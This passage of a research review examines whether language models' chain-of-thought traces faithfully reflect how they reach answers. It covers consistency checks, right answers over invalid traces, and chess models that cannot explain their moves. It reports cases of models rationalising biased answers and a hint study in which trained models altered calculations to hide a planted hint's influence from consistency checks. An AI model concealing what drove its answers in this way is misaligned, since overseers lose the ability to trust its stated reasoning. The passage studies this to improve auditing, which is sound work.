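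$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

The study's proposition is that a faithful model always scores 1 if the judge is perfect. The proof is that a stage generated from the previous one must be consistent with it.

But one stage can cause the next without being a sensible reason for it. For example, describing a clear road might always lead a model to write that an obstacle is ahead, and then to brake. Changing the description would change the justification and then the path, so the trace records exactly how the model arrived at braking. It still doesn't show genuine reasoning, because a clear road is no reason to brake. The proof therefore also has to assume that the model reasons sensibly at every stage.

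A model that fails to detect a cyclist and writes that the road is clear has perceived the scene wrongly, but it may have reported its perception accurately. The study's results suggest that this distinction matters in practice. After SFT, the description matched the camera image in 48 per cent of the model's traces on German roads, and 28 per cent of the traces passed all five checks.

The chosen manoeuvre matched the path in only 60 per cent of the traces, which is harder to excuse. In one published example, a version of the model trained only to reduce path errors writes that it should slow down, then speeds up.

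*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, avoids the problem by defining faithfulness to require soundness as well as accuracy about the model's process. A confused trace is therefore unfaithful even if it accurately reports the model's confusion. But a failed check then doesn't show whether the model reasons badly or its trace misrepresents its reasoning. These faults need different remedies, which is a good reason to keep validity and faithfulness separate.

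The premise is more plausible for the last link, between the trace's conclusion and the answer. If a trace ends at 22 and the model answers 24, something outside the trace caused the difference, but it may only be chance, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If the model gives 24 a probability of 5 per cent after its trace, one answer in twenty will be 24 by chance. A chess model that regularly plays moves it rated lower is therefore much better evidence of a hidden influence than a single mismatch. Always taking the most probable token removes the mismatches caused by random sampling.

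### Right answers over invalid traces

As in the shopping sum, an answer can agree with a trace whose steps are wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need tasks in which a program can check every step.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about a supplied text. Each training trace included the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. For example, one question was where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. According to the text, he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. They trained some models on correct traces and others on traces with the wrong question type and the wrong fact, always followed by the right answer.

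On these questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B answered 53 per cent correctly after training on correct traces, 64 per cent after training on wrong traces and 60 per cent after training without traces. On a second dataset, accuracy was 26 per cent with correct traces and 20 per cent with wrong ones. Wrong traces did surprisingly little harm, though they do not generally help.

A consistency check would catch many of the wrong traces. For example, after training on wrong traces, Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then answered with the museum. The results for bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, are more worrying, because 72 per cent of responses combined a right answer with a wrong trace and only 23 per cent had both right. However, a bAbI question typically needs about three supporting facts, so a trace that missed one of them may have counted as wrong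 even though it led to the right answer.

Bhambri and colleagues also conclude that correct traces and correct answers are statistically independent. But they tested only the models trained on wrong traces, and that training had itself removed most of the connection. Even for those models, failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded every step of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and a program could replay a model's trace to check whether it followed the algorithm. On mazes like those in training, one model found a correct path 80 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of those paths had valid traces. In a separate run on a smaller dataset, the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell to 52 per cent on mazes that needed longer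 searches than any in training.

They then gave each training maze a trace from a different maze. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the September 2026 arithmetic study, did the same with word problems. The two results differ sharply. The table shows the share of correct answers on familiar mazes and on the longest arithmetic problems seen in training.

| Traces used in training | Mazes | Arithmetic |
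|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 24.7% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 98.8% |
| From another problem | 83.3% | 19.9% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones, so the benefit can't have come from a record of the right search. It may have come from the extra computation that a long output allows. In arithmetic, irrelevant traces were no better than none, so the content evidently mattered. The maze result shows that a trace can improve answers without containing relevant reasoning, but not that this usually happens.

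Valmeekam and colleagues also applied GRPO with a reward for correct paths. In the model trained on a different style of maze, accuracy rose from 56 to 89 per cent while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent. In the first model, accuracy rose by about ten points and validity stayed near 98 per cent. The checking program also marks a trace invalid if it leads to a different path from the answer, so some of the fall could be because more traces disagreed with their answers.

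The arithmetic study is the cleanest of the three because its main model was trained only on valid traces. It trained a 124-million-parameter model on problems requiring up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones, with 4,096 problems at each length.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
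| Trace the program could not read | 1 | 54 | 352 |
| Trace that looks sound but does not fit the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

A few other errors account for the rest. The program could not read nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations. The 384 invalid traces that look sound matter more here, because a reader who checked only the sums would accept them. They make up 16 per cent of the correct answers at that length.

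Even that figure may be a little high, because the program is stricter than a human marker. In the paper's example, a problem states that two quantities are equal. The program would reject a trace that used one in place of the other, even though the substitution is valid and gives the right total. When a step really is wrong, a consistency check would catch it only if the answer didn't match the trace.

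The same study shows how training can produce a trace that only looks planned. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. But the training traces also contained only the necessary quantities. When the experimenters trained a model on traces that calculated everything, it calculated everything too. When they asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem, the share of correct answers with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent at 20 operations, and most of the extra steps were for answering the original question. Leaving out unnecessary steps was partly a habit the model had learned from its examples, although it usually still left them out when the question changed.

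### Skill without words

A model may also play chess well without being able to explain its moves. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, only on chess positions and their best moves. KinGPT can't write a sentence, but it found a correct move in 84.6 per cent of positions from checkmate puzzles.

Tang compared KinGPT with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that another team had trained to write reasoning before its move. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3 per cent of the time, against a reported 53.6 per cent for C1-4B. The two models were tested on different samples of the same puzzle types, because the other team had not released its puzzles, and KinGPT got credit for alternative solutions to some of the checkmate puzzles. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points.

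KinGPT's skill is narrow. A version trained only on positions from games between chess engines found the right move in 2.2 per cent of puzzle positions and a legal move in 28.3 per cent. The amount of training data differed as well as the type of position, since that version was trained on about 55,000 positions and the puzzle version on more than 13 million. Tang attributes the high scores to pattern-matching.

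None of this shows whether C1-4B uses its reasoning, since one person can work out a sum that another has memorised. But given KinGPT, we can no longer argue that a chess model must have reasoned in words to find its move. KinGPT also makes the latent-skill explanation of mismatched chess traces more plausible.

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* tested whether models can describe a skill they have learned. Besides chess and the invented board game, it included two simpler tasks for Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In one, the models learned to sort numbers in increasing order. In the other, they looked up the numbers for two symbols in a table, subtracted the smaller from the larger, and found the colour listed for the result in a second table. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed with every example, so a model almost certainly had to calculate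 the difference internally to answer correctly. An accurate explanation would have to include that step.

As in chess, the models could not reliably explain what they had learned to do. They did best on sorting, but sometimes described the rule as a kind of alphabetical order. Even their good explanations of sorting are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could see its own sorted list while explaining the rule, and anyone could infer the rule from that list.

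In another version of the lookup task, which used addition instead of subtraction, the models often described the rule correctly after training. However, they had guessed the same rule about as often before any training. Their explanation was true and agreed with their answers, but they had not necessarily learned it by observing their own reasoning. Researchers who test explanations need a similar comparison with the model before training, since a correct explanation may just be the most obvious guess.

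The failures may be partly due to the narrow training, which in chess also damaged the models' general ability to explain the game. Either way, an auditor still can't rely on the explanations that come with good answers.

### A consistent trace can leave out the cause

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions that need opposite answers. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. In one of those 126 attempts, it argued that places on different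 continents are not really south of one another.

Each trace leads to its own answer, so each would pass a consistency check. The fault appears only when someone compares the two traces. Neither mentions the order of the places, which seems to have influenced the answer.

The test covered 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met all three of these conditions:

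- accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points;
- the less accurate version was the one whose correct answer went against the lean.

By this standard, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are now old, and the newer ones among them were not always better. The test detects only one kind of hidden influence, and only when it is strong enough to reverse many answers, so the low figures do not mean that almost all the traces were faithful.

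Another possible explanation, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, and the model then reasons accurately from different facts each time. That would be another case of confused reasoning with an accurate report. They still favour the view that models justify answers they already lean towards, partly because they could detect some of this leaning in the models' internal states before the trace began, though they call the evidence preliminary. They also describe this kind of consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the recall explanation is right, however, a model could be faithful without being consistent in this way.

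Planted hints give experimenters more control, because they know what the trace ought to mention. Dhoot used them on four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, taken after pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Each checkpoint gave 20 responses to each of 100 questions, and each question came with a block of metadata that named a wrong option as the answer. Dhoot kept only questions that the pretrained model answered correctly at least half the time without a hint. An LLM judge decided whether a trace concealed the hint's influence.

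The pretrained model followed the hint in about one response in ten and had the highest rate of concealment, but that rate was mostly due to the format of its responses. In 85 per cent of the responses counted as concealment, it rambled without engaging with the metadata, and in others it wrote nothing or put its reasoning after the answer.

After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often but concealed it in only 43 per cent of those cases. After DPO, concealment rose above 50 per cent. The final reinforcement learning stage made the model follow hints less often but hardly changed how often it concealed them. So in this model, the rise in concealment came from DPO rather than outcome-only reinforcement learning.

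The change in the traces is more revealing than the rates. After SFT, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and then chose the metadata's answer. After DPO, it often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through, so that its calculation arrived at the hinted option.

A program that compares the calculated result with the answer would fail the SFT trace, which shows the hint's influence, and pass the DPO trace, which hides it. Training could therefore raise a consistency score by making traces less informative about what determined the answer. Dhoot tested one series of models with one kind of hint. A smaller replication on GPQA, another question set, showed a similar pattern with more uncertainty.

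### What a trace can still tell us

Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace may give enough insight for a particular task, and they do not require it to match the internal computation step by step. They object to treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks, which they estimate about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on the subject do. They recommend continuing to use traces to communicate, since an expert can verify a written argument.

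Stated reasoning can be useful even if it isn't faithful. If every step of a model's proof is correct, the conclusion is true however the model found it. If a model invents a line to justify a chess move and an engine confirms the line, the reader learns why the move is good, even though the model may have played it for a different reason.

Written steps can also help a model reach the right answer, since accuracy in arithmetic was higher with correct traces than with none. Scrambling the tokens in roughly the first tenth of the training sentences barely changed that accuracy. Scrambling the first 30 per cent lowered accuracy at 15 operations to 74.9 per cent, still three times the rate without traces. None of these models' traces was valid, so a trace may carry useful information even when a program rejects it as a derivation.

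A model's reasoning is harder to hide when the model needs written steps to complete the task. Dhoot reports that, in an earlier replication, 11 models readily followed simple hints but wrote out the calculation when a hint required one, so a reader could see how they used the hint. Lanham and colleagues similarly argue that a trace has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the model has not settled on an answer before writing the trace, though it can still mislead.

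The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends on the task. If a model cannot do a long calculation without writing, the trace has to contain that calculation in some form, so a valid trace that leads to the answer is fairly good evidence of how the model got there. Agreement is much weaker evidence on chess puzzles, because a model far smaller than any of Kim and colleagues' can solve most of them without writing any reasoning.
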